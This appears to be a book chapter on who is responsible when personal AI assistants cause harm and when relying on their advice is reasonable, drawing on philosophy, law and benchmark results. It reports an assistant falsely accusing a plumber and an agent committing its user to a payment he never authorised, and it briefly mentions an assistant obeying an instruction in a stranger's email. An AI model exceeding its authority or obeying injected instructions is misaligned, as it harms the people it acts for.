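Matthias thought that the maker of an ordinary machine transfers control to the operator through the operating manual, which specifies what the machine will do. Even a candle has an implicit manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. A learning machine can't have a complete manual. In one of his examples, a lift system that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but it couldn't have predicted that particular wait. Because such a system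 learns by trial and error, its designer has to permit some errors. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up these machines, so he concluded that morality and law would have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Step 2 is only partly true of a personal assistant. Matthias contrasted neural networks with older programs whose stored rules people could read and correct. An assistant has features of both, because nobody can simply read what its model has learned, but people can read and edit its plain-text memory files. If the accusation had come from a note saying "Owen double-bills", Ana could have found and deleted it. But it came from the model misreading two invoices, which she could not have foreseen by reading the files.

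Step 1 can also be challenged. Matthias drew on Fischer and Ravizza's idea of control but required a choice among alternatives, which they deny is necessary for responsibility. He also treated moral and legal responsibility together for most of the argument, although a person may owe compensation for something nobody would blame her for.

### The earlier choice

Ana and Ben each chose to let an assistant post in a chat, though neither chose the accusation. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, uses this kind of earlier choice to answer Matthias. Its example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He can't control the car during the seizure, but most people would hold him responsible because he knew the risk and decided to drive. The tracing condition for meaningful human control relies on a similar idea. According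 to the chapter, a person is responsible if she helped to cause the harm, could weigh the decision, and knew or should have known what might follow.

Ben meets these conditions, but so does Ana, who knew that assistants sometimes make false statements. Under the chapter's principle that people are responsible for the risks they take, she would be as much a candidate for punishment as he is. That seems too harsh. The epilepsy example is persuasive largely because the driver shouldn't have taken the risk. If he had gone ten years without a seizure and his doctor had cleared him to drive, he would still know that a seizure was possible, but few people would blame him if he had one. A builder must have taken an unreasonable risk to be blameworthy, and Ana arguably didn't.

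The chapter concedes that a gap may remain when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Whether Ana could have foreseen the harm depends on how we describe it. She could easily have foreseen that the assistant might say something false about somebody, but she could hardly have foreseen that it would confuse two drain invoices. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) accepts that foreseeing a general kind of failure helps establish a duty of care, but doubts that it shows how to divide fault among a user, a developer and others.

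### What is left of the gap

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle she can't control or predict and makes no effort to reduce the risks. The vehicle injures bystanders, and its autonomy plainly doesn't excuse her. Königs infers that responsibility gaps can arise only when nobody was careless or malicious, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to specify when that happens. He also argues that people still have a reason to take care if carelessness is still blameworthy, in response to the fear that gaps would encourage bad behaviour by letting people escape blame.

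On this view, Ben's case leaves no responsibility gap, and only Ana's might. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that there are any gaps. They think a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of someone who designed, made or regulated it. If we add users to their list, Ben is indirectly to blame, and the harm that Ana's assistant did is a blameless accident. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, also denies that there are gaps, but on the grounds that the practice of holding people responsible is flexible enough to adapt to new technology.

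The tile comparison leaves out the person who might have done the assistant's work. If Ana had employed a secretary who misread the invoices and told the street that Owen was a cheat, the secretary would have been to blame. Johannes Himmelreich uses this kind of comparison to define a responsibility gap as a case in which nobody is responsible for what a machine did, although a person who did the same thing would have been. Königs objects that whether there is a gap then depends on which person we imagine, since a secretary might have had an excuse. Still, the comparison with a secretary explains why Owen may feel that someone is missing, because Ana used an assistant in place of a person he could have blamed.

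Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that both Matthias and the people who dismiss his worry have too narrow a view of it. They distinguish gaps in four kinds of responsibility:

- culpability, or deserving blame for a wrong
- moral accountability, the duty to explain one's reasons to other people
- public accountability, the duty of officials to explain themselves to the public
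- active responsibility, the duty to promote shared goals and prevent harm in advance

Public accountability hardly applies to a private builder, but Ben's case shows a gap in active responsibility. It never occurred to him that a tool he had built for his own convenience gave him duties to a plumber. That doesn't excuse him, but it suggests that telling builders about such duties at set-up might prevent more harm than blaming them afterwards.

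Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also discuss a comparison with bridges, which sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions and no one is culpable. They reply that it is an open question whether people can set standards of reasonable care for AI as they do for bridges. This is a serious difficulty for Königs, because he needs such a standard to separate careless builders from unlucky ones. Ana had no equivalent of an engineer's building code, only her own idea of what to test. Perhaps a hundred messages were enough, or perhaps she should have kept the assistant from discussing named people at all. Ana and Ben are easy to tell apart, but many builders fall between them.

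### Blame, explanation, repair and liability

Owen may care less about finding a culprit than about learning what happened, clearing his name and recovering £600. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people can owe an explanation without being at fault. He borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver fulfilled his duty to guard against accidents but still caused one, and he would wrong the parents if he told them it had nothing to do with him. Kiener concludes that a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. The answer can be short, and it may persuade the listener that no blame is due.

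Many philosophers would disagree, because they think people must answer only for what reflects their own judgment, and the driver's judgment was sound. On their view, he might owe the parents kindness but not an explanation. The case for an explanation is stronger with an assistant, because the builder usually has information the victim needs. Only Ana can look up what her assistant had read and whether it accused Owen anywhere else, and she can do so only if she kept the records.

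On Kiener's account, the model developer and the author of the agent software may also owe Owen answers. He therefore thinks the difficulty with AI is that many people are responsible, and that adding another does not reduce what the others owe. People may not ordinarily judge this way. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants rated the human user's role lower when the story included a developer, although their ratings of the AI hardly changed.

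A duty to repair the harm also differs from blame. Königs calls it moral liability for damages, and thinks it may be fair to make people pay for harm even if they are blameless. The argument for holding Ana liable would be that somebody has to bear the loss, and she added the assistant to the chat for her own convenience while Owen had no say. She can also easily post a correction. One objection is that who pays then depends on luck, since a hundred other builders may have been just as careful and harmed nobody. Insurance would answer much of this objection by spreading the cost among builders.

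Another objection, from *How to Count AIs* (2026), is that making a person pay for a harm she couldn't practically have prevented does nothing to deter it. But the payment compensates Owen, and the prospect of paying may affect whether people connect an assistant to a neighbourhood chat.

| What a builder may owe or deserve | What it depends on | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | Carelessness or malice | No | Yes |
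| An explanation | Contributing to a harm she had a duty to guard against | Yes | Yes |
| Repair | Disputed; perhaps imposing a risk for her own benefit | Probably | Yes |
| Legal liability | The law where the harm occurs | Varies | Probably |

### What the law requires of private builders

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The section comes from AB 316, which became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect on 1 January 2026. It contains no exception for private use, so it would cover both Ana and Ben if they lived in California.

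The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault. The section also doesn't create a new ground for suing anyone. Owen would need an ordinary claim, and an analysis by the California Legislature (2025) restates the general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Ben would have little defense, whereas Ana could produce her tests and argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen the mistake. A defendant in California therefore can't plead that the assistant acted by itself, but can still use part of Matthias's argument by pleading that nobody could have foreseen what it did.

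The EU's AI Act places duties on "deployers", the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Article 3(4), which has applied since 2 February 2025, excludes anyone whose system is "used in the course of a personal non-professional activity". Ana isn't a deployer when her assistant chats about the drain, but she would be if she were a freelance designer and it answered her clients. The exclusion frees private builders from the Act's duties for deployers, such as overseeing high-risk systems. Whether they have to compensate anyone is mostly a matter for national law.

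An animal's owner or keeper can be liable for harm it causes without being at fault. Section 3342 of California's Civil Code makes a dog's owner liable when it bites someone who is in a public place or lawfully on private property, even if the owner did not know it was vicious. In England and Wales, section 2 of the Animals Act 1971 makes the keeper of an animal of a dangerous species liable for any damage it does, with a few exceptions. For other species, liability depends on whether the animal was likely to cause that kind of damage or to cause severe damage, whether this was due to characteristics that are unusual for the species or appear only in particular circumstances, and whether the keeper knew of them. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords held the keepers of horses that had taken fright and escaped liable for a road accident, although the keepers had not been negligent.

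These provisions are in force, but none covers software. A legislature that wanted a similar rule for assistants would have to decide whether they are more like dangerous animals, such as tigers, or domestic ones, such as spaniels. The answer might depend on each assistant's permissions.

Employers and other principals can also be liable without personal fault. Under section 2338 of California's Civil Code, a principal is responsible for an agent's negligence, and for wrongful acts that the agent commits as part of the principal's business. Section 2296 provides that "any person may be an agent", so this rule doesn't seem to cover an AI assistant, which resembles an agent but isn't a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that existing law treats AI as an object whose owners, makers or users may be liable for the harm it causes.

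Yao proposes borrowing from these rules anyway. An employer is generally liable if a delivery driver causes a crash during a small detour, but not if the driver was on business of his own. Yao would similarly use the log of a user's interaction with an assistant as evidence of when the assistant departed from the task the user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). He told the organisers that he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost €4,000 to attend. He had authorised the agent to seek access, but not to commit him to a large payment.

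The analogy is weaker when it comes to the victim's interests. A driver who goes off on his own business can be sued himself, but Owen can't sue an assistant. If Ana escapes liability because her assistant strayed from its task, he has to recover the money from a company or bear the loss himself. Liability is harder to avoid under contract law. Section 1633.14 of California's Civil Code allows automated programs to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. If Ana's assistant orders £400 of pipe that she never wanted, she may have to pay for it, however carefully she set the assistant up.

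None of these rules helps a victim who can't find the builder. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* compares this problem to stepping in chewing gum, where somebody is responsible but has long since gone. MJ Rathbun's operator, who came forward only anonymously, is similarly hard to find. *How to Count AIs* suggests that the law may eventually have to require people to run capable agents through limited-liability companies. A victim would then know whom to sue, and the builder could lose no more than she had invested in the company.

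### "I control it" and "it acted alone"

A builder may say "I control it" when her assistant does well and "it acted alone" when it does harm. Both statements can be true if something changed in between. The developer might have replaced the model without telling her, or the assistant might have obeyed an instruction in a stranger's email. Similarly, a driver can say that he had control of his car until a hidden defect made the brakes fail.

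Nothing like this happened to Ana. The same model with the same settings wrote two hundred useful replies and one false accusation. If control means meeting the tracking condition, whether she controlled the assistant depends on what kind of error this was. If the assistant would have accused Owen whenever two invoices looked alike, its useful replies may have been luck, and she was wrong to say that she controlled it. If one error in two hundred is within a reasonable threshold for this task, she did control the assistant, and the accusation was one of the errors she had accepted by using it. Either way, she has to give up one of the statements.

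Matthias's account allows her to keep both. She controls what the assistant predictably does, such as posting the date of the next repair, and nobody is responsible for the unpredictable accusation. But to be consistent, she then has to treat good surprises the same way. If the assistant had noticed a neighbour's remark about a smell of gas and urged him to call the emergency line, she couldn't take credit for the warning while denying blame for the accusation.

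Even when an AI system did act alone, that clears its builder of only some charges. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering the attack on Shambaugh. If that is true, the operator did not act out of malice, but may still have been careless and may still owe him something. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could voluntarily bridge a responsibility gap. Ana could try to do so by telling her neighbours, on the day she connects the assistant, that she will correct and pay for its mistakes. Owen could then hold her to that promise without showing that she controlled the reply.

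## When relying on machine guidance is reasonable

Ana would be rash to promise to pay for her assistant's mistakes unless she expected few of them. She needs similar confidence when she acts on its advice. Suppose it recommends replacing her boiler instead of repairing it. She knows little about boilers, and the assistant has processed the manual, the service history and several hundred complaints from other owners, so following its advice seems sensible. Whether she should follow it depends on how well the assistant does on questions like this one, how well she would do without it, and whether a good result is all she wants from the decision.

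### Reliance, trust, deference and dependence

People rely on something when they act on its output or leave a task to it, expecting it to do well. A commuter who glances at the station clock and starts running is relying on the clock.

Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes reliance from trust. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. People who trust someone count on that person's good will. They accept that the person could harm something they care about, and are confident that this won't happen. They also leave the person some discretion, within limits that most people can work out. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because she thinks it would look better has gone beyond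 what the parents entrusted to her, however kind her motives.

Patients often trust their doctors in this sense, but a patient may instead count only on a doctor's training and her fear of losing her licence. Pettit (2004) makes a similar point about doctors and drivers, and thinks it would be presumptuous to say that ordinarily relying on them means treating them as trustworthy.

On Baier's account nobody can trust a satnav, because it has no will. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes another form of trust, which people can have towards objects when they rely on them without thinking about whether they are reliable. New climbers worry about the rope, so they practise falling until they stop worrying and can concentrate on the climb. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but doesn't trust it. Likewise, a driver who checks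 each turn against the road signs only relies on a satnav, while one who follows its directions absorbed in conversation trusts it. Because trust in Nguyen's sense is a disposition not to question, one odd route needn't end it.

Deference is adopting a system's judgment in place of one's own because the system gave it. A driver defers if he thinks the ring road is quicker but goes through the town centre because that is the satnav's route. Dependence is reliance that a person can no longer give up without serious disadvantage or loss of ability.

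A person can rely on, trust, defer to and depend on an assistant that picks their reading. Ana relies on hers if she reads the five articles it selects each morning, and she trusts it if she never wonders what it left out. If an article looks worthwhile to her but she closes it because the assistant ranked it low, she is deferring to the assistant. She depends on it once she can no longer follow the news without it. Dependence doesn't require trust. Baier mentions shoppers who still buy from the local shop after a poisoning because they have nowhere else to buy food, but who now do so with suspicion.

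### Raz's argument

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, implies that Ana has reason to treat a directive as binding if following it would make her conform better to the reasons that already apply to her than working out for herself what they require. Her reasons about the boiler, such as its cost, its safety and two children who feel the cold, existed before the assistant gave any advice. The assistant doesn't add to them, but it may be better than Ana at working out which option they favour.

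Raz developed the thesis mainly for laws and governments, and later applied the same reasoning to expert advice. Darwall (2011) objects in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* that doing better by following someone is the wrong kind of reason to think they have authority. A neighbour may understand boilers much better than Ana does, but that gives him no right to order her to buy one. This objection is serious for a theory of government but matters less for an assistant, because Ana can have good reason to follow its recommendations without owing it obedience.

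Raz also claimed that a justified directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it was based on, and that she shouldn't just weigh it alongside them. Many people find this harder to accept. One argument for it is that weighing the directive alongside those reasons would count some of them twice. The assistant has already taken the price of a new boiler into account, so if Ana weighs its recommendation against the price, she gives the price more weight than it deserves.

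His other argument concerns accuracy. If Ana follows the assistant only when she has reached the same conclusion herself, she does exactly what she would have done without it, so she can gain from it only by following it when she disagrees.

### When the two disagree

Suppose Ana faces a long series of choices between two options, one of which is right. On her own she is right 70% of the time, and the assistant is right 85% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that her being wrong about a question makes the assistant no more likely to be wrong about it. In 1,000 such choices, the results would on average be:

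| Who is right | Calculation | Number of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.70 × 0.85 | 595 |
| Only the assistant | 0.30 × 0.85 | 255 |
| Only Ana | 0.70 × 0.15 | 105 |
| Neither | 0.30 × 0.15 | 45 |

Ana and the assistant disagree in 360 cases, and the assistant is right in 255 of them, or about 71%. Ana makes 850 good choices if she always follows the assistant, 700 if she always follows her own view, and about 775 if she tosses a coin whenever they disagree.

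She can do better than 850 only if she can tell which recommendations are wrong. Let *h* be the share of the assistant's 105 mistakes in these disagreements that she overrules, and *f* the share of its 255 correct answers that she overrules by mistake. Her gain over always following it is

105*h* − 255*f*

which is positive only if *h* is more than about 2.4 times *f*. If she overrules 40% of its mistakes and only 10% of its correct answers, she gains about 16 good choices in 1,000. If she overrules 40% of its mistakes and 20% of its correct answers, she loses 9.

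People can sometimes spot a mistake without being good at the task. Raz gave the example of adding up about thirty numbers, only one of which includes a decimal fraction. If the total is a whole number, it is wrong, and anyone can see this without redoing the sum, even if the error is tiny. Ana may notice that the advice about her boiler assumes it burns gas, when it burns oil. She then has good reason to reject the advice, though she still doesn't know whether to repair the boiler.

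The arithmetic doesn't quite support Raz's claim that a directive should replace one's own weighing. Ana's 70% is an average, and she may feel nearly certain about some questions. If she is right 95% of the time when she feels that sure, she should overrule an assistant that is right 85% of the time on the same questions. She can't do this if she sets her own view aside altogether. *Against Deference to Authority* raises a related objection to Raz's account of law, arguing that by his own standard people do better with a habit of obeying legitimate law than by treating the law as excluding their other reasons. Habits save time, can reduce bias, and let people respond fluidly to circumstances. A habit of following an assistant would be much like Nguyen's trust, since the person would follow ordinary advice but stop when something looked clearly wrong.

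This works only if feeling sure is a good sign of being right. If Ana feels just as certain when she is wrong, the advice she confidently overrules will mostly be good. Experiments can measure how often people follow advice they should reject, or reject advice they should follow.

It also matters whether Ana and the assistant make errors independently. If they do, they are right in 595 of the 640 cases where they agree, or 93%. But they may share errors because they learned from the same web pages, or because Ana learned most of what she knows from the assistant. Suppose shared errors raise the number of cases in which both are wrong from 45 to 100, while each is right as often as before. They are then right in only 87% of the cases where they agree. Ana also has less reason to overrule the assistant, because it is now right in 80% of their disagreements.

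### Its record on this kind of question

An overall score of 85% could hide large differences in accuracy between kinds of question. Suppose three quarters of Ana's questions are about things like boilers and contracts, and on these the assistant is right 95% of the time and she is right 65% of the time. The rest are about people she knows, on which it is right 55% of the time and she is right 85% of the time. Overall, the assistant is still right 85% of the time and Ana 70%, so she would be right 85% of the time if she followed it on everything. If she follows it about boilers and contracts and trusts herself about people, she is right 92.5% of the time, even if she can't tell which of its individual answers are wrong.

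Raz's thesis allows for this, because a person can have reason to follow an authority on some questions but not others. But Ana has to know which questions those are. Raz requires that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises his theory for this requirement in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The requirement is demanding for someone who consults an assistant because she can't judge the answers.

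Ana can learn something about the assistant's reliability from the results of its advice. She finds out the same evening whether a restaurant was any good, but she may not know for ten years whether replacing a boiler was wise. If she leaves her job on the assistant's advice, she will never see how staying would have turned out. Published tests can fill part of the gap because they compare a model's answers with known ones across many cases, though they cover questions about contracts much better than questions about her brother.

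The record also has to belong to the system Ana is using now. Nguyen points out that Google Search consists of modules from thousands of researchers and institutions, which keep revising them, so it can change without its users noticing. An assistant can change too, because its developer can replace the model and its own notes accumulate. When Nguyen's climbers decide whether to trust an old rope, the manufacturer's good intentions matter less than how much use and abuse that particular rope has had. An assistant that has spent a year condensing Ana's remarks into rules has a similar history of use. She could keep twenty old questions whose answers she now knows, and ask the assistant those questions again after each update.

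Nguyen doesn't think people should try to test everything they use. They have too little time and attention for that, so they have to take some things for granted, as they do their own memories. He reserves the word "gullible" for someone who lets any new technology into their thinking quickly and eagerly, without considering how it may change them.

### Whose purposes it serves

Raz's test concerns Ana's reasons, but the company that provides an assistant also has its own, as does Baier's shopkeeper. His customers can rely on his concern for profit to make him guard against poisoners. They can also trust him to want them unharmed, at least as long as this doesn't conflict with his profits. A provider usually has a commercial interest in giving good advice, since people leave assistants that advise them badly. Its interests may diverge from Ana's when a seller pays it, as sellers will under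 Meta's plan to charge businesses for sales that Muse helps to complete.

A commission doesn't by itself make reliance unreasonable. Suppose that, left to herself, Ana would choose home insurance that costs £120 a year more than the best policy for her. Her assistant favours insurers that pay its provider, and it picks a policy that costs £50 a year more than the best one. She still does better by following the assistant, so it passes Raz's test, although an adviser without commissions would serve her better.

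Unlike random error, this sort of bias affects predictable questions. If Ana knows how the provider earns its money, she knows where its advice is most likely to be wrong, which gives her some of the ability she needs to overrule it. She can ask another company's assistant about insurance and keep following her own on how to descale a kettle. She loses this advantage if the provider doesn't disclose its fees. The provider could also introduce fees after she has stopped checking its advice, and if she trusts it in Nguyen's sense, she would have no particular reason to start checking again.

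### Questions without a correct answer

The 85% figure makes sense only if the question has a correct answer. Raz's own example, the choice between law and the clarinet, may not have one. An assistant can still help by reporting what clarinettists earn and how many hours junior lawyers work, and it may rule out a bad law school. But if neither choice is correct, an assistant that recommends law can't be more accurate than the person asking.

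Following such a recommendation differs from tossing a coin when many people do it, because a model may give much the same answer to everyone who describes a similar situation. Each person's choice would be sensible, but as a group they might include a great many lawyers and very few musicians.

Other questions have a correct answer only after somebody has chosen a standard. The best five articles for Ana could be those she will enjoy most, be glad to have read, or find most useful in improving her vote at the next election. An assistant might be very accurate by any of these standards, but whoever picks the standard largely decides which articles she gets. In a ready-made product, that may be the provider.

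### Decisions worth making oneself

The second condition of Raz's thesis is that acting on the right reasons in the matter is more important than deciding for oneself. He therefore accepted that a person may have good reason to ignore a better judge.

Suppose an assistant could predict more accurately than Ana which of two men she would be happier with. Many people would think she should still choose for herself, even if they trusted the prediction. A marriage she entered on a recommendation would lack something both partners probably want from it. Similarly, if Ana owes her brother an apology for the dinner her assistant refused, the assistant may well word it better than she can. But her brother wants to know that she thought about what happened, so the assistant's version could still be a worse apology.

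In these examples, people value making the choice themselves. That value has limits, and even a person who likes to make her own decisions lets a surgeon decide where to cut. Ana might happily accept a chance of a good dinner that is 15 percentage points lower for the pleasure of finding a restaurant herself in a strange city, but she would be foolish to accept the same loss of accuracy about whether two medicines are safe to take together.

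She may also have reason to practise making a decision that she will one day face without help. That depends on how prolonged use of an assistant affects people's abilities, which is a separate question.

### An adviser for moral questions

Moral decisions test all of these conditions at once. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence*, proposed software that would recommend the morally best option according to the user's own principles. They begin with small failures, such as that of someone who cares about the environment but often puts cups in the wrong bin because she doesn't know what they are made of or where the bin's contents go. She falls short of her own standard because she lacks time and information.

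Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would get its criteria from the user. She could state them herself, or answer questions about particular situations and let the software work out rules from her answers. It would then gather the relevant facts, compare the options, and rank them by how well they met her criteria. The adviser is modelled on Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, has no personal interest or passion, and is always consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, who would give everyone the same verdict, the adviser would give conditional verdicts, in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Its makers would add a few "moral filters", chosen with the help of experts, so that it wouldn't recommend killing or stealing.

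Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such an adviser would respect and even enhance the user's autonomy. This is convincing in the cup example, where the user supplies the principle and the software finds the right bin. They also imagine a version for people who want to be good Catholics but don't know which principles apply, in which a Catholic expert supplies the criteria. That user chooses the expert, but the expert does most of the moral thinking, so she is closer to Raz's subject, who follows someone else's judgment because it is better than her own.

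They expect some of the advice to be hard to accept and see this as a benefit. If the adviser told a utilitarian to give away half her income, she might decide to give a third, or conclude that she wasn't a utilitarian. Either way, she would have compared her principles with her reactions and adjusted one of them. But the advice only gives her an opportunity to do this, and she could also follow or ignore it without reflecting.

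Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, proposed a different kind of system, which would hold a dialogue with the user and leave the conclusion to her. In Nautilus' *Can AI Help Us Be Better People*, one researcher says that systems that start from a person's values and recommend the best course of action won't improve her capacity to make her own decisions, whereas dialogue can improve her moral judgment. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI can do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it aims to increase their capacity to decide reflectively, rather than influence their behaviour directly. *AI Moral Enhancement* proposes several AI "mentors", each trained in a different wisdom tradition, partly so that people don't treat a single system as an oracle and stop thinking.

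A Socratic dialogue suits a person who has the facts but hasn't thought hard enough about them. It is not much use to a shopper who has already decided that animal welfare matters and needs to know which egg farm is telling the truth. Ana could try to build a system for either situation with a few lines of instructions, and could reasonably want both.

### The objection from moral understanding

Few people think less of a driver who follows a satnav without knowing why its route is quicker, but many are uneasy about somebody who follows moral guidance without knowing why it is right. The philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential explanation in "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009). A person can come to know from a reliable friend that an action is wrong without understanding why. To understand why, she must grasp the reasons well enough to explain them in her own words and reach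 the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills thinks this understanding matters because a good person does what is right for the reasons that make it right, and can justify herself to others.

Suppose Ana's mother promised a ring to Ana's sister but left it to Ana in her will. Ana asks her assistant what to do, it recommends giving her sister the ring, and she does. She has probably done the right thing. But if her sister asks why she changed her mind, Ana can only say that the assistant recommended it. A month later, she finds letters that her mother had also promised to her sister, and she has to ask the assistant again.

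One reply is that understanding can come later. A student may look up the answer at the back of the book and then work out how to reach it. Similarly, Ana can ask the assistant for its reasons and argue with them. This answers the objection if she does so, but not for a person who takes the top option from a ranked list without examining the reasons for it.

David Enoch gives a different reply, which concerns the people a mistake would hurt. If Ana is more likely to wrong her sister by relying on her own judgment than by following a better judge, insisting on her own judgment puts her sister at greater risk for the sake of Ana's moral understanding, which looks self-indulgent. Someone who agrees with Hills can answer that good conduct includes more than avoiding wrong acts, and that a sister might prefer a fair-minded Ana who sometimes errs to one who looks up the answer. That answer is less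 persuasive when the stakes are higher. For example, a patient whose doctor is unsure whether to break a confidence would surely want the doctor to consult someone wiser.

Enoch's reply depends on Ana knowing that the assistant is the better judge, which is very hard to establish for moral questions. A cold house shows that the advice about the boiler was bad, but there is no comparable sign for the advice about the ring. Anyone testing moral advice would have to judge the answers by their own moral views. This difficulty might explain the unease about moral deference without any appeal to understanding.

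One exception is the common case in which someone accepts a principle but fails to apply it to themselves because they are angry or stand to gain. An assistant can help then without having better moral views than Ana's. It could ask whether she would think it fair for her sister to keep the ring if their positions were reversed. Supporters of either design could welcome that question, which leaves the judgment to Ana.

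### What assistants do when asked to decide

A general-purpose assistant may not behave like either design. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 models supported their users' agency, which they define as a person's capacity to shape their future willfully through action. They chose six behaviours, had GPT-4.1 write and select 500 messages from imaginary users for each, and had another model, o3, grade the replies. Each reply started with ten points and lost some for each listed fault. For example, one imaginary student asked for help understanding why a statistic was falling, but didn't want a direct explanation. A reply with guiding questions and a suggested experiment kept all ten points, while one that simply explained the answer lost them all.

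| Behaviour | What the model should do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Accept an unusual value that the user states | 42.1% |
| Correct Misinformation | Point out a false statement without being asked | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Leave a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Guide the user without giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Decline to become the user's partner, friend or professional adviser | 33.0% |
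| Ask Clarifying Questions | Ask for crucial missing information | 24.2% |

Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser would need to do well on the first behaviour, because it has to work from the user's values even when they are strange. In these tests, a user who cares a great deal about palindromes might have to choose between them and money, and models often steered users towards the conventional benefit. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but scored lowest on this behaviour, at 25.1%, while Meta's scored highest, at 56.2%.

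A Socratic assistant would need to encourage learning. The typical reply gave a detailed explanation and then stated the answer, although the user had asked the model not to. A builder who wants a Socratic assistant may therefore need to do more than write "ask me questions and don't give me answers" in a file, because models trained to answer questions may still answer them despite the instruction.

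The tests of important decisions come closest to Raz's problem. The imaginary user asked the model to make a major decision, promised to act on the answer, and gave a reason for not deciding alone, such as stress. Most models expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. By developer, scores ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's. Among OpenAI's models, they ranged from 48.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-4.1-Mini.

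A low score here isn't necessarily a fault. Sturgeon and colleagues assume that people shouldn't rely on current models for consequential decisions after one short exchange. That is reasonable when the model has only a paragraph about someone's life, but less obviously so when an assistant has a year of notes and a good record. On Raz's argument, an exhausted person might have reason to want a clear recommendation from such an assistant. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria involve disputed values, and they warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

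People also disagree about what supports agency. When 468 people graded 900 of the replies, an individual's grades agreed only weakly with the average of the others' (0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The grading model agreed more closely with the human average, at 0.58. Because the benchmark covers only what models wrote in reply to one invented message in English, it doesn't measure whether anyone's judgment got better or worse.

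All 25 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave quite differently. Within the study, twelve of the older models scored under 10% for asking clarifying questions, while the four best recent ones, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, scored between 62% and 81%. Some changes went against what Sturgeon and colleagues favoured. Claude 3.5 models scored about 90% for declining to take the place of a friend or professional adviser, but Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%, so a builder who had chosen Claude for that behaviour could have lost it by upgrading.

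## Who makes the decision when a person follows machine advice

Ana has to name one of fourteen secondary schools within reach for her son. Her AI assistant reads the inspection reports, ranks the schools by exam results and recommends one. She spends ten minutes on its summary and writes that school's name on the form. If the assistant had ranked the schools by how much pupils improve after they arrive, a different school would have come top, and she would probably have named that one instead. Although only Ana could fill in the form, and she could have named any of the fourteen, it isn't obvious that she chose the school.

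### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem in firms. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the outcome. A boss who has the right to pick an investment but knows little about the options will usually approve whatever a well-informed subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has most of the real authority.

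In their model, some options are so bad that picking blindly is worse than doing nothing. The boss finds out what the options are worth with probability E, and the subordinate finds out with probability e. If she finds out, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he does, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it. On average that is worth a fraction α of B to her, and α is close to 1 when the two of them want similar things. Before subtracting the cost of finding out, her expected benefit is

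E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

Suppose the right school is worth 10 to Ana, her assistant works out the options 90% of the time, and α is 0.8. If ten minutes of reading gives her a 20% chance of knowing which school she would prefer, the assistant's proposal settles 72% of such choices, and her expected benefit is about 7.8. If she spends three weekends visiting schools and raises that chance to 50%, the assistant's proposal settles 45% of them, but her expected benefit rises only to 8.6. Unless she values making the choice herself, that gain may not be worth three weekends. A sensible person can therefore give away most of her real authority while keeping every right to decide, and Raz would not object if the assistant is the better judge.

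Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that affect how much real authority a subordinate has, and people often get an AI assistant because they are overloaded. They also saw a benefit in giving subordinates real authority, because an employee whose boss keeps overruling him has less reason to look into the options. That benefit hardly applies to an AI assistant, which will read fourteen inspection reports no matter how often Ana has ignored its advice.

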